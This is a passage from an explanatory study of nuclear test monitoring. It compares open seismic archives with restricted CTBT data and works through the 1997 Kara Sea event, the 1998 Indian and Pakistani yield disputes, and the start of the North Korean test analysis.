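The open and official networks used the same equipment in many places. David Simpson, then president of IRIS, said that more than 50 of the stations required by the treaty were IRIS stations already operating. At those sites, a single seismometer could supply data both to the treaty's monitoring system and to any scientist who wanted to check the system's conclusions.

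## Since 1996: open archives and restricted treaty data compared

On 3 September 2017, P waves from North Korea's sixth nuclear test reached Wake Island, a US territory in the Pacific about 4,300 km from the test site. A GSN seismometer and IMS underwater microphones (hydrophones) both recorded them. The seismometer data went to a public archive, and the hydrophone data went to the IDC in Vienna.

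### The open route

The USGS operates the seismometer at Wake. EarthScope took over operation of the GSN's other main group of stations from Project IDA in September 2024. EarthScope is the consortium formed when IRIS merged with another research body in 2023.

At the station, a digitiser turns the seismometer's voltage into a stream of whole numbers, called counts, each with a precise time. The station transmits these to a data centre, and EarthScope's archive stores them under codes for the network, the station, the position of the sensor and the channel. Anyone who wants the record supplies those codes with a start and an end time. In the format given in EarthScope's *Executing the scripts*, a guide to its free download tools, a request for ten minutes of vertical ground motion at Wake would be:

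`IU WAKE 00 BHZ 2017-09-03T03:30:00 2017-09-03T03:40:00`

The explosion took place at 03:30, and the P wave appears about 7 minutes and 25 seconds into the record.

GSN data are open to everyone, but the archive also holds some restricted data, mostly from temporary field stations whose owners keep the recordings private for a while. Users of restricted data needed new credentials when EarthScope moved its waveform service to the cloud in January 2026 (Trabant, 2026, *EarthScope fdsnws-dataselect service has moved*).

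The same kind of request works at many archives because they share formats. In 2013 the International Federation of Digital Seismograph Networks (FDSN) published a standard for three services, which return waveforms in miniSEED format, station descriptions in StationXML format, and lists of events. A single program can query any data centre that follows the standard, so a researcher studying a small explosion can easily gather records from several countries. EarthScope's *NSF National Geophysical Facilities Web Services* also describes a service that looks up stations at several data centres at once.

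Counts are not yet ground motion. The number of counts for a given movement depends on the seismometer, the digitiser and the frequency of the wave. The station description therefore includes the instrument response, a formula for how the whole system changes the size and timing of the signal at each frequency. If D(f) is the recorded signal at frequency f, G(f) is the motion of the ground and R(f) is the response, then:

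D(f) = G(f) × R(f), so G(f) = D(f) / R(f).

Suppose the response at 1 cycle per second is a billion counts for each metre per second of ground velocity. If a P wave has an amplitude of 200 counts, the ground moved at up to 200 nanometres per second. Dividing by 2π gives the ground's greatest displacement, about 32 nanometres.

If the published instrument response is wrong by a factor of two, the station's mb will be off by 0.3, and with a magnitude-yield slope of 0.75, the yield estimated from that station will be off by a factor of 2.5. The correct response also depends on the date, because technicians replace instruments. EarthScope's *fetch-scripts* describes free tools that can download the matching response together with the waveforms.

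Anyone with the waveforms, the instrument response and free software can repeat a published analysis, provided the author states which stations, time windows and filters were used. *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* (Gibbons, 2022) includes a 13-line program that downloads and plots the Wake Island records of the 2017 test. A reader who runs it gets the same waveforms as Gibbons and can then change the filter, add stations or try another method. If the reader reaches a different conclusion, the two can look for the step where their analyses differ.

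### The treaty route

The treaty lists the IMS stations by location. The 50 primary seismic stations send data continuously, and the 120 auxiliary ones send data when the IDC asks for them. The plan also includes 11 hydroacoustic stations, 60 infrasound stations (for low-frequency sound in the air) and 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive material. With 16 laboratories, the total is 337 facilities. The Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025) put the number in operation at 307, about 90 percent of the total.

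Host states own and operate the stations, which send their data to Vienna over a dedicated network of satellite and land links. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, digital signatures and GPS timestamps let the IDC check that nobody has altered the data on the way. This matters because a station's host may itself be suspected of testing.

Computers at the IDC process the signals and, after one hour, issue a first list of events based on the primary seismic stations and the hydroacoustic stations. The IDC uses this list to decide which auxiliary data to request. A second list, at four hours, adds data from the auxiliary and infrasound stations, and a third, at six hours, adds data that arrived late.

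Analysts then correct the automatic results and issue the Reviewed Event Bulletin within two days. They reviewed roughly 100 to 300 new events on a typical day, according to Oleson's *Beyond the bomb* (2015). Evidence from radioactive particles or gas can take days or weeks longer.

The IDC sends raw data and bulletins to national data centres, which are usually earthquake institutes or radiation agencies. Their staff log in through secure accounts. For countries without specialists, the CTBTO provides training and a software package.

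The IDC also screens out events that look natural, but Randy Bell, then its director, told Oleson that it does not decide whether an event was nuclear. Member states decide whether anyone has violated the treaty.

### What the treaty and the access policy allow

Article IV of the treaty, in the text published by the CTBTO, gives all States Parties "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to all data, raw and processed. If one state asks the IDC for expert help in identifying the source of an event, every other state can see the result.

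Because the treaty is not in force, a Preparatory Commission runs the system and gives full access to any state that has signed. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, so their governments have no right to the treaty data. Indian and Pakistani scientists can still download GSN data like anyone else.

The treaty is less clear about access for people outside government. Article II requires each state to keep confidential any data received "in confidence" from the organisation, and under Article IV states must follow that rule when they use IMS data. But Article IV also provides that the treaty does not restrict the international exchange of data for scientific purposes. Seismologists have cited this provision in favour of open release, but it does not require the organisation to publish anything. In practice, as Gibbons explains, the public can get IMS data freely only when the host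 state chooses to release them.

The Preparatory Commission set the rules for outside researchers in CTBT/PC-14/1/Annex II. One of its appendices, CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors*, covers scientific organisations working for the treaty's secretariat. A contractor receives only the data it needs for its task and may name up to three people to request the data. It may not pass the data on, and it loses access when the contract ends.

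Contractors may publish their research, but they must send the secretariat an advance copy. The secretariat has five working days to object, and it checks that the publication is limited to scientific achievements. Contractors can use treaty data to improve a detection method, but the policy excludes IDC products for specific verification cases and bulletins that include event screening, the IDC's own sorting of suspicious events.

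### The virtual Data Exploitation Centre

Other scientists apply for access to archived IMS data through the virtual Data Exploitation Centre (vDEC). They pay nothing but accept legal obligations under an agreement. *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science* (2018) describes this agreement as a "zero-cost contract" and mentions contracts signed since 2011.

CTBTO's *vDec* sets out the procedure for requesting data. The programme is generally open to organisations rather than individual researchers. The applicant fills in a web form describing the project and how the data will be used, and the CTBTO decides whether the project is scientifically viable. If it approves, everyone taking part in the research and the person legally responsible for the organisation must sign a confidentiality contract.

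The limit of three authorised people applies here too, and each must state their nationality. The CTBTO provides data only for the period and region that the study needs. Researchers may publish their findings but not the raw data. The vDEC page does not list the advance-copy rule, but it refers applicants to the policy that contains it. It is therefore unclear how strictly the CTBTO applies the rule to vDEC users.

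Gibbons points out that vDEC supplies only archived data, so researchers cannot use it to monitor events as they happen. This seriously limits anyone trying to check a claim soon after a suspected test. An outside scientist would need an institution willing to sign, a written proposal and approval before seeing the recordings, which national data centres would have had from the start.

The system has still supported good research, including a study of undersea eruptions at Monowai, a volcano in the Kermadec Arc north of New Zealand. But a reader who doubts a result based on vDEC data needs a separate contract to get the waveforms, because the researchers' contract forbids sharing them.

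### Where the two systems overlap

Nearly 30 GSN stations now send data directly to the IDC, about the same as the 29 that GSN (2007) reported. David Simpson of IRIS counted more than 50 shared stations in 1996. His figure may have included sites outside the GSN, or stations listed in the treaty that never began sending data to the IDC. The GSN and the treaty network also share equipment for sending data, and the GSN has used the CTBTO's communications links for some of its stations.

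Host governments have opened other parts of the IMS. Since December 2014, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have released data from five of the 11 hydroacoustic stations. Four use hydrophones, and the fifth, on Tristan da Cunha in the South Atlantic, uses seismometers on land.

This release let Gibbons plot the Wake hydrophone and seismometer records together without signing a contract. The P wave from the North Korean test was clear on all six hydrophones. Gibbons measured the small delays between its arrivals and found that it came from about 300 degrees, the direction of the test site. It crossed the hydrophones at an apparent speed of about 15 km a second, ten times the speed of sound in water, so it had travelled through the Earth.

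The open hydrophones also allow continuous monitoring. Gibbons proposes an automatic detector that would report signals almost as soon as they reached the stations. Outsiders can't build one for the two closed hydrophone stations. They could also lose access to the open stations, because each host government can withdraw its data at any time.

### How well open stations can replace closed ones

Gibbons also looked for open seismometers near the closed hydroacoustic stations. Six of the treaty's 11 hydroacoustic stations have hydrophones suspended in a layer of the ocean where sound travels very long distances. The other five, called T-phase stations, have seismometers near steep coasts, where they record the seismic waves produced when underwater sound hits the land.

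The closest matches are for two closed T-phase stations, HA02 in western Canada and HA05 in Guadeloupe. Each uses a pair of seismometers, and each seismometer has an open counterpart almost beside it. Gibbons expects the open and closed waveforms to be nearly identical after correction for the instrument responses. Gibbons based this judgement on location and, using no closed data, could not compare the records directly.

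The closed hydrophone stations are HA03, off Chile, and HA04, at the Crozet Islands in the southern Indian Ocean. Both have open seismometers nearby, but these are weaker substitutes because underwater sound loses energy when it turns into a seismic wave at the coast, and a single seismometer cannot measure the wave's direction as accurately as a group of hydrophones. Gibbons suggests using these seismometers to judge whether the closed data are worth investigating.

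Even nearby sensors can record different signals. After the 2017 test, the hydrophones north of Wake picked up a second wave that had bounced off the Earth's core. This wave was not visible on the seismometer or on the hydrophones to the south.

For the remaining two closed stations, HA06 on Socorro in Mexico and HA07 on Flores in Portugal, Gibbons found no open substitute.

The survey covered only the hydroacoustic network. Replacing a closed seismic array would be harder, because arrays are more sensitive than individual stations (CTBTO, 2022). By the √N rule, an array of nine sensors can improve the signal-to-noise ratio threefold. A single open seismometer beside the array would have a detection threshold up to half a magnitude unit higher, so the smallest explosion it could detect would be about three to four times as large, depending on the magnitude-yield slope.

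In *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* (2026), Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, gives a detection limit of 500 tons for the IMS as a whole. By the standard formulas, an explosion of that size has an mb of about 4.2 at Semipalatinsk and 3.7 in Nevada. The 500-ton estimate is fairly cautious, near the upper end of the National Research Council's worldwide range for 2007.

Open stations have no single detection threshold because their density varies widely. Terry Wallace, a seismologist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Oleson that national networks monitor their own regions in more detail than the IMS does. Elsewhere, the IMS can be the only source of data, according to *The Value of Open Data from Globally Distributed Geophysical Instrumentation Networks* (Woodward and Hafner, 2021).

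| | Open archives | Treaty data for governments | Treaty data through vDEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone, without a contract | States that have signed the treaty | Mainly organisations with an approved project |
| Delay | Real time for the GSN | Event lists from one hour; reviewed bulletin within two days | Archived data only, after approval |
| Coverage | About 150 GSN stations, plus many regional networks | 170 planned seismic stations, plus three other types of network | Only the period and region the study needs |
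| Sensitivity | Best near dense regional networks | About 500 tons worldwide, lower in some regions | Same recordings, but only those supplied |
| Reproducibility | Anyone can repeat the analysis | Other signatory states can repeat it | Others need their own contract |

### The arguments over opening the treaty data

The main argument for restricting the data is that they belong to the host states, which the treaty organisation depends on to run the stations. A sensitive seismometer also records mine blasts and conventional military explosions, and the treaty obliges the organisation to protect information about civil and military activities. A government might be less willing to host a station if anyone could study its recordings.

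But some hosts have accepted publication, including the nuclear organizations in Kazakhstan and Pakistan that host GSN stations. States own the data and may release it, and three governments have published hydroacoustic records.

A second concern is the IDC's neutrality. The treaty leaves governments to judge whether a country has tested, and such a finding could lead to an inspection or sanctions. If the public treated IDC bulletins as verdicts, governments might put pressure on the analysts who write them. William Potter, director of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Oleson that the CTBTO's data are credible partly because the organization's orientation is technical rather than political.

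This is a better reason for withholding the screened bulletins than for withholding the waveforms, because a waveform contains no judgement about who broke the treaty. The access policy already treats the two separately.

CTBTO officials also make public statements about disputed events. In 2025 Xyoli Pérez Campos, director of its IMS division, said that research on telling explosions from earthquakes had been key to confirming that two small events in Iran in October 2024 were natural. After American officials accused China of a secret test, the organisation said that its station had recorded two very small events but that it could not determine their cause from these data alone, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Outsiders can check such statements only if they can get the recordings.

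Supporters of restriction may also fear that someone working from raw data will announce a nuclear test before the IDC's analysts have finished their review. The analysts check the automatic lists because these contain wrong and missing signals. This concern justifies a short delay at most, because a hasty analyst can already use open stations. Closing the IMS data also makes it harder for careful scientists to correct a false claim.

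Seismologists began asking for full access soon after governments signed the treaty. In 1999 the Seismological Society of America and the American Geophysical Union urged the release of all IMS data "without any restriction or delay", in a statement reproduced by Science Blog. The International Union of Geodesy and Geophysics (1999) passed a similar resolution, which also asked for the IDC to supply the data to other seismological data centres.

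Governments have only partly loosened the rules. Bell told Oleson that using the data for anything except test monitoring had once caused concern. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami changed this view, and the CTBTO now has agreements to supply data to tsunami warning centres in 21 countries. It can therefore share data quickly for other purposes when its members agree.

Openness can also improve the monitoring. Bell pointed out that what the IDC regards as noise may be a useful signal to another scientist. If that scientist finds a better way to detect it, the IDC can use the method to look for smaller explosions. Supporters of vDEC could reply that its users already provide this benefit.

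A vDEC applicant has to know in advance which data to request and why. With an open station, as Gibbons notes, a user can find out within seconds whether an event produced a visible signal. Woodward and Hafner, both then at IRIS, told a CTBTO conference that open networks had led to discoveries far beyond their original purpose, including earthquakes caused by glaciers and a constant "hum" of the Earth. They credited these discoveries to unrestricted data that were easy to find and well documented.

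For verification, the strongest argument is that outsiders could check governments' claims. Floyd writes that the system "gives the world a way to check", which is true for governments, including many that could not afford their own monitoring. SSA and AGU's *The Capability to Monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) Should be Expanded* (2023) reports 185 signatories, so a government making a false claim has many potential critics with access to the same data.

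However, those governments may have diplomatic reasons to keep quiet, and the public cannot tell whether they are silent because they agree. In the dispute over Soviet yields, American scientists used public records to challenge their own government's estimates while the official corrections were still secret.

Releasing only part of the data would answer most of the objections. Host states could publish waveforms and instrument responses, perhaps after a short delay, while the IDC kept its screened bulletins for governments. A state could do this for its own stations without waiting for other states or amending the treaty, as Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have done with their hydroacoustic data.

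## 1997–1998: the Kara Sea event and the Indian and Pakistani tests

In the two years after states began signing the CTBT, outside seismologists checked nuclear claims by three governments. In 1997 American officials suspected Russia of a secret test, but open seismic records pointed to an earthquake. In 1998 India and Pakistan announced nuclear tests and claimed yields several times larger than most foreign seismologists estimated from the records.

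### The suspected Russian test

On 16 August 1997, stations in northern Europe recorded a seismic event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons until 1990. American satellite images from 14 and 16 August showed activity at the test site that looked like preparations for a nuclear explosion.

*False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) reports that Secretary of State Madeleine Albright sent Moscow a formal message on 20 August asserting that an explosion had probably taken place. The Washington Times reported the suspicion on 28 August, and government spokesmen said the event had "explosive characteristics". Russia replied that the event was a small earthquake (Cerniello, *Investigating Seismic Event Near Russian Nuclear Test Site*).

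The error came partly from a coincidence. The United States monitored the test site with FINES, a station near Lahti in Finland that is almost equally far from the test site and from the true source of the waves. At FINES, the delay between the P and S waves nearly matched the delay for the Soviet test of 24 October 1990. Analysts inferred that the new event was at the test site too, although the delay does not show direction. They also left out stations that did not belong to the US monitoring system, so their first error ellipse covered both places.

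Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, compared records of the two events from the GSN station at Kevo, in northern Finland, and found that the delay was about eight seconds longer in 1997. They put the 1990 explosion 1,048 km from Kevo and the 1997 event 1,127 km away. By these estimates, the two events were at least 79 km apart, whatever their directions from the station.

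Hans Hartse of Los Alamos National Laboratory added data from the GSN station on Spitsbergen in *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997). The two distances placed the event beneath the Kara Sea, more than 100 km southeast of the test site.

The official international system also did well. A prototype of the IDC, in Arlington, Virginia, automatically located the event about an hour after it happened, using three stations. It added a fourth station within four hours and a fifth within ten, and its final location used six. The nearest IMS station, the ARCESS array in Norway, was out of operation that day, but error ellipses based on different models of the Earth's structure all lay in the Kara Sea. Ringdal (1997), of the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, also placed the event at least 100 km from the test site.

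Kevo's archive helped to identify the event as well as locate it, because the station had recorded several earlier Soviet tests. Richards and Kim found that the August 1997 event's P waves were much weaker relative to its S waves than they were in the tests. They had no Kevo record of an earthquake for comparison, so they relied on earlier studies of earthquakes in the region. Hartse compared the event with regional earthquakes directly and found that, at frequencies above 4 cycles per second, its P/S ratio fell among theirs and was well separated from those of explosions at Novaya Zemlya and elsewhere in northern Eurasia.

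A nearby aftershock about four hours later also suggested that the event was not an explosion. Arms Control Today's *Testing the CTB Regime* gives the two events as equivalent to about 100 and 10 tons of TNT. The water above the source was around 400 m deep, so a test there would also have required a vast drilling operation. Ringdal found that the available data did not resolve the source's depth, so seismologists could not use it to rule out an explosion.

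Richards and Kim, Hartse, and van der Vink and colleagues (including Terry Wallace of the University of Arizona) all concluded that the event was an earthquake. Van der Vink and colleagues blamed the false alarm more on flawed method than on bad luck, because analysts using all the available data would have known within hours that the event was offshore. University seismologists checked for themselves by faxing each other seismograms of the event and of earlier earthquakes and explosions, as one of them described in the Los Angeles Times article *Fallout From a Nuclear Nonevent*.

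### How the official assessment changed

Nilsen (1997), writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, reported that by mid-September a classified Air Force study had also found that the event was most likely a small earthquake, about 130 km from the test site. Later that month, officials of the Defense Special Weapons Agency and the National Security Council still described the event as unresolved or open to other interpretations. The Pentagon had given the director of the prototype data centre permission to present the basic IMS data at a research symposium on 25 September, but this permission was later withdrawn.

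The CIA gave its verdict on 4 November. Its director, George Tenet, relied on a panel of experts he had appointed, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Accepts 'Seismic Event' Was Not Russian Test* (1997). The panel found that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at the test site. According to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, the panel did not determine whether the cause was an earthquake or a conventional explosion.

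The case for an earthquake was stronger than the panel's wording suggests, because a low P/S ratio counts against a chemical explosion as much as against a nuclear one. Lynn Sykes, who had challenged the official yield estimates in the 1980s, argued in an article for the Federation of American Scientists that the delay occurred because high officials find it difficult to say an allegation was false once it has gone up the chain of command.

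The activity at the test site remained unexplained. The panel agreed with CIA analysts that Russia had probably been conducting weapons-related tests on the island in August. These may have been subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States conducted such experiments in Nevada, and the CTBT does not prohibit them. The preparations look almost the same from above as those for a nuclear test, and seismic networks normally do not detect the experiments.

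Seismologists could therefore show that the Kara Sea event was not a test, but could not determine what Russia had been doing on land. Richards and Kim thought stations could monitor the site down to magnitude 3 or perhaps lower. They estimated that a magnitude 3 signal could come from a well-coupled explosion of about 50 tons or a fully decoupled one of a few kilotons.

### The yields announced in May 1998

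On 11 May 1998 India announced that it had set off three nuclear devices simultaneously at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. It gave yields of 43 kilotons for a thermonuclear device (a hydrogen bomb), 12 for a fission device and 0.2 for a smaller one. It announced two more explosions on 13 May, with a combined yield of 0.8 kilotons. Pakistan responded with five announced tests on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May.

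Wallace estimated the yields from 22 stations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated*. His results were close to those of van der Vink and colleagues:

| Date and country | Announced total | Wallace | Van der Vink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May, India | about 55 kt | 10–15 kt | about 12 kt (range 5–25) |
| 13 May, India | 0.8 kt | at most 0.1–0.15 kt | at most 0.01 kt, or 0.1 kt if poorly coupled |
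| 28 May, Pakistan | 40–45 kt | 9–12 kt | about 10 kt |
| 30 May, Pakistan | 15–18 kt | 4–6 kt | about 5 kt |

A paper in *Science* by Brian Barker and 18 co-authors put the Indian explosions of 11 May at 9 to 16 kilotons. Wallace co-wrote both this paper and the article by van der Vink and colleagues, so it was not a fully independent check. Early estimates were higher, with scientists at US weapons laboratories favouring about 15 to 25 kilotons (Physics Today 1998). The USGS later lowered its first magnitude for the event from 5.4 to 5.2.

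The yield estimates for the Pakistani tests have a weaker basis. Van der Vink and colleagues equate magnitude 4.6 with about 10 kilotons for the 28 May test but 5.2 with only 12 kilotons at Pokhran, and they do not explain the difference. For mb 4.6, the Semipalatinsk formula gives 1.6 kilotons and the Nevada formula quoted by Khalturin and colleagues gives 7. Bowers, Douglas and colleagues measured a higher mb of 4.9 in *Seismological identification of the 1998 May 28 Pakistan nuclear test* (2002). The same formulas give 4 and 16 kilotons for that magnitude.

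Pakistan's announced total still looks too high. Even by the Nevada formula, 40 kilotons should have produced an mb of about 5.2. The records are therefore stronger evidence against the announced total than for any particular yield.

### India's case for a larger yield

Scientists at India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), which had taken part in the tests, defended a total yield of about 58 kilotons for 11 May. In *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran*, Sikka, Roy and colleagues (1998) argued that foreign seismologists had used an average magnitude that was too low, because signals from the two large explosions overlapped, and a magnitude-yield formula for the wrong kind of geology.

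Wallace used the Semipalatinsk constants, with *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75. The BARC scientists used 4.04 and 0.77, as Frontline's *Spectral defence* (2009) gives them, and raised the magnitude to 5.39. The yields implied by each combination show how much depends on each correction:

| Magnitude | Semipalatinsk constants | BARC constants |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 (prototype IDC) | 5 kt | 18 kt |
| 5.2 (USGS) | 10 kt | 32 kt |
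| 5.39 (BARC's corrected value) | 18 kt | 57 kt |

The figure for India needs both corrections. Changing the constants triples the estimate, and raising the magnitude from 5.2 to 5.39 increases it by roughly three-quarters.

The argument about overlapping signals relies on the positions of the shafts, 1 km apart on an east-west line. Waves from the two explosions would reach a station to the north together. At a station to the east or west, one set would arrive slightly later, and the crests and troughs would partly cancel. The BARC scientists plotted magnitudes from 160 stations against direction, and the values peaked towards the north, as the argument predicts.

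Wallace found no such pattern in the USGS data. The BARC scientists replied that those data included few stations to the north and about 70 in one narrow band of directions to the northwest. That is a reasonable criticism of his check, but their explanation requires an implausibly large effect. In *Monitoring of the Indian underground nuclear tests of May 1998*, Kvaerna (1998), also at NORSAR, lists the speeds at which the P waves crossed ten distant stations. At the nearest, a P wave arrives about 8 seconds later for every extra 111 km of distance, so a 1 km separation between shafts changes the arrival time by at most 0.07 seconds.

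If two equal waves with a period of one second are out of step by 0.07 seconds, their sum loses less than 3 percent of its amplitude. This lowers the magnitude by about 0.01, whereas the BARC and USGS values differ by 0.19. The calculation ignores echoes from the surface and any difference in firing time, but van der Vink and colleagues also rejected the interference argument, because the stations lay in many directions and recorded waves with a broad range of periods.

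The geological argument is harder to dismiss. American critics had used a similar one against their own government's estimates of Soviet yields. In *Body-wave magnitude bias between Pokhran and eastern Kazakh nuclear test sites*, Sikka, Roy and Basu (2002) claimed a magnitude bias of about 0.4 between Pokhran and Shagan River. Some American explosions also had larger yields than the Semipalatinsk formula would suggest. The Rulison test, in sedimentary rock, had a yield of 43 kilotons but an mb of only 5.3.

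But an example from Colorado cannot establish the right constants for Rajasthan. Van der Vink and colleagues cited earthquake recordings as evidence that the region around Pokhran transmits seismic waves well. Barker and his co-authors averaged the P waves' strength at each frequency over 20 stations and found that the result was closer to that for Shagan River explosions than to that for Nevada explosions. According to Frontline, the plot that *Science* later sent to the BARC scientists does show Pokhran closer to the Shagan River curve.

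BARC's constants also depend on the yield of India's only earlier test, in 1974. The scientists chose a curve that passed through the official yield of 12 to 13 kilotons. Using stations that recorded both tests, they calculated that the 1998 explosions were 4.45 times as powerful, or 53 to 58 kilotons. But P. K. Iyengar, a leader of the 1974 test and later head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, put the 1974 yield at 8 to 10 kilotons. Sublette (2001), in *What Are the Real Yields of India's Test?*, compared the 1974 crater with those of American tests and estimated about 8 kilotons.

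If the 1974 yield was 8 kilotons, BARC's own ratio of the 1998 yield to the 1974 yield gives 36 kilotons for 1998. The ratio is also disputed. Van der Vink and colleagues put it at about 2, using records from an array in Canada, but the BARC scientists' figures for what is apparently the same array imply more than 4.

In 2009 S. K. Sikka, one of the scientists involved in the tests, added that the 1974 device had been in sandstone and shale at 107 m, and the 1998 thermonuclear device in granite at about 230 m. He likened the 1998 waves to those of French and American explosions of about 60 kilotons in granite. If the rock was so different, the 1974 test is a poor guide to the 1998 one. Granite usually passes more energy into seismic waves than soft rock does. If it did so here, part of the increase in magnitude came from the rock, and the true yield ratio was below 4.45.

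Surface waves gave the BARC scientists another estimate. From an average Ms of 3.62, they calculated:

log10(Y) = (3.62 − 2.14) / 0.84 = 1.76, or about 58 kilotons.

The exact agreement is misleading. Walter, Rodgers and colleagues (2005), in *The May 18, 1998 Indian Nuclear Test Seismograms at station NIL* (the date in the title should be 11 May), found that the surface waves recorded in Pakistan were upside down compared with those of a pure explosion. They favour the explanation that the blast released stress in the surrounding rock, like a thrust earthquake of about magnitude 4.0, and that this release dominated the surface waves. An Ms measured from such waves is therefore a poor measure of yield.

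Measurements from the test site could settle the matter. In *The recent Indian nuclear tests*, Sikka, Nair and colleagues (2000) reported that their seismic estimates agreed with radiochemical analysis of debris from the explosions. Outsiders have not been able to check this, because only Indian scientists had access to the site.

On balance, the BARC scientists showed that 10 to 15 kilotons is too narrow a range for an uncalibrated site, but they did not make a convincing case for the official figure of 58. A total in the low tens of kilotons would require only modest differences from Semipalatinsk, while 58 depends on both a doubtful magnitude correction and favourable geology.

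The yield mattered partly because a low one might mean that India's hydrogen bomb had failed. Wallace thought 10 to 15 kilotons was too small for a full thermonuclear test. Ray Kidder, a former weapons designer at Livermore, disagreed. Alan Cogbill of Los Alamos told the Los Angeles Times that seismologists cannot infer the type of device. The BARC scientists pointed out that the United States had tested a thermonuclear device of only 2.3 kilotons.

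### The open station at Nilore

The best foreign recording of the Indian explosions came from Nilore in Pakistan, about 750 km from Pokhran. The University of California San Diego had installed this GSN station and ran it with Pakistan's nuclear establishment. Kvaerna calls Nilore an auxiliary IMS station, while van der Vink and colleagues write that the IMS had no stations operating in India or Pakistan. Outside scientists could use Nilore's records in either case.

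They could not do so for the whole month. Kvaerna mentions gaps on 11 May, the day of the main Indian test. On 28 May, Nilore stopped transmitting two hours before Pakistan's first explosion, and van der Vink and colleagues treat the stoppage as an advance signal of the test.

Stations elsewhere recorded the explosions despite the interruption. The prototype IDC used records from 65 stations for the Pakistani test of 28 May and 51 for the one on 30 May. An open network in Kyrgyzstan also recorded the first, according to UC San Diego's *1998 Pakistan underground nuclear tests*. But the interruption deprived seismologists of the kind of nearby record most useful for finding small explosions. Nilore was working at the time of India's announced tests on 13 May, and its record from that morning shows no sign of them.

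### A yield limit from the absence of a signal

No station outside India is known to have recorded the explosions of 13 May. The organisation run by Frank Gaffney, an American critic of the treaty, took this as proof that a country could test without being caught. But a dozen specialists told *Science* that the network should easily have detected the 800 tons India claimed, and most thought it would have picked up 100 to 200 tons. If they were right, the explosions were smaller than India claimed, and the network did not fail.

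Kvaerna used the explosion of 11 May to calculate the largest event that the stations could have missed. At Nilore, the P wave on that day was 937 times as strong as the background noise, and the event had an mb of 5.0. An explosion at the same place with a P wave only as strong as the noise would therefore have had an mb of:

5.0 − log10(937) = 2.03.

Kvaerna then measured the ground motion on 13 May at the times when waves should have reached each station. He put the upper limit on the magnitude of any explosion at mb 2.4, with 90 percent confidence, because a larger one would have produced more motion than the instruments recorded.

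This method worked below the normal detection threshold because India had announced the time and place, so an analyst could set a limit from even one quiet record. Locating an unannounced explosion would have required a clear signal at three or more stations, which Kvaerna estimated would take a magnitude of about mb 3.5.

Kvaerna did not convert his limits into yields. The table below does so with both sides' constants, and also with the slope of 1.0 that the National Research Council prefers for small explosions:

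| Constants | Limit with Nilore (mb 2.4) | Limit without Nilore (mb 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk, slope 0.75 | 2 tons | 9 tons |
| Semipalatinsk, slope 1.0 | 9 tons | 28 tons |
| BARC, slope 0.77 | 7 tons | 33 tons |
| BARC, slope 1.0 | 23 tons | 72 tons |

Even the highest of these is less than a tenth of the announced 800 tons. The figures in the right-hand column matter because Pakistan had an interest in the result and its nuclear establishment helped to run Nilore. Without Nilore's readings, the data from the distant stations still contradict India's claim.

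The announced time does not need to be exact, because Kvaerna's limit stayed below mb 2.5 for hours around it, apart from a brief rise when waves from an earthquake in Java reached Nilore. The important assumption is that the devices of 13 May were as well coupled to the rock as those of 11 May. Later Indian press releases said the explosions had taken place in a sand dune, and loose sand transmits energy poorly. Van der Vink and colleagues allowed for this by raising their limit from 10 to 100 tons.

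Hiding an 800-ton explosion would have taken much more muffling. BARC's formula gives an mb of about 4.0 for an explosion of that size in rock. For the magnitude to stay below 2.4, the waves would have to be nearly 40 times weaker, which approaches the effect of full decoupling. Nothing indicates that India tried to decouple the explosions, and it had little reason to hide tests it was about to announce.

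Barker and his co-authors had set a limit of 30 to 300 tons by scaling down from their estimate of the 11 May yield. The BARC scientists replied that if that yield was about 60 kilotons, the limit would rise to between 100 tons and 1 kiloton, close to the announced figures.

The scaling is legitimate, but only the top of the new range would fit India's claim. Barker's team took the smallest detectable event to be magnitude 2.5, which is 2.5 units below the prototype IDC's value for 11 May. Even with a slope of 1.0, a 60-kiloton explosion on 11 May implies a limit of 60 / 10^2.5 = 0.19 kilotons (190 tons) for 13 May. The slope of 0.75 to 0.8 that the BARC scientists themselves used lowers the limit to less than 50 tons. To reach 800 tons, they have to assume both their preferred yield for 11 May and much poorer coupling on 13 May.

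There is evidence that India's low-yield tests were nuclear, although some American experts suggested that India had set off only chemical explosives. Attarde, Shukla and colleagues (1999), in *Fission Signatures of Tests on Sub-Kiloton Devices*, reported fission products in samples from boreholes at the sites of the small explosions. One of them, zirconium-95, has a half-life of about 64 days, so it could not have been left over from India's 1974 test. The samples are India's own and the paper derives no yield from them, but the findings are consistent with the seismic limits if the devices had yields of tens of tons rather than hundreds.

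## 2006–2017: North Korea's declared tests and the disputed event of 2010

North Korea has announced six nuclear tests, all underground at a mountain site near the village of Punggye-ri. Outside seismologists could not put instruments there, so they relied on stations in neighbouring countries. The most useful open station was the GSN's MDJ at Mudanjiang in northeastern China, less than 400 km from the site.

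The announced tests were easy to recognise. A suspected test in May 2010 was much harder to identify because its signals were about 300 times weaker than those of the smallest announced test. Seismologists still disagree about whether it was an explosion.

### Locating the six tests

North Korea fired its tests within a few kilometres of each other, which suits the method of relative location. Suppose a second explosion takes place a distance d from the first. Its waves arrive a little early at stations on the near side and a little late at stations on the far side. At station i, the shift is:

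Δt_i = Δt_0 − (d / v) × cos θ_i

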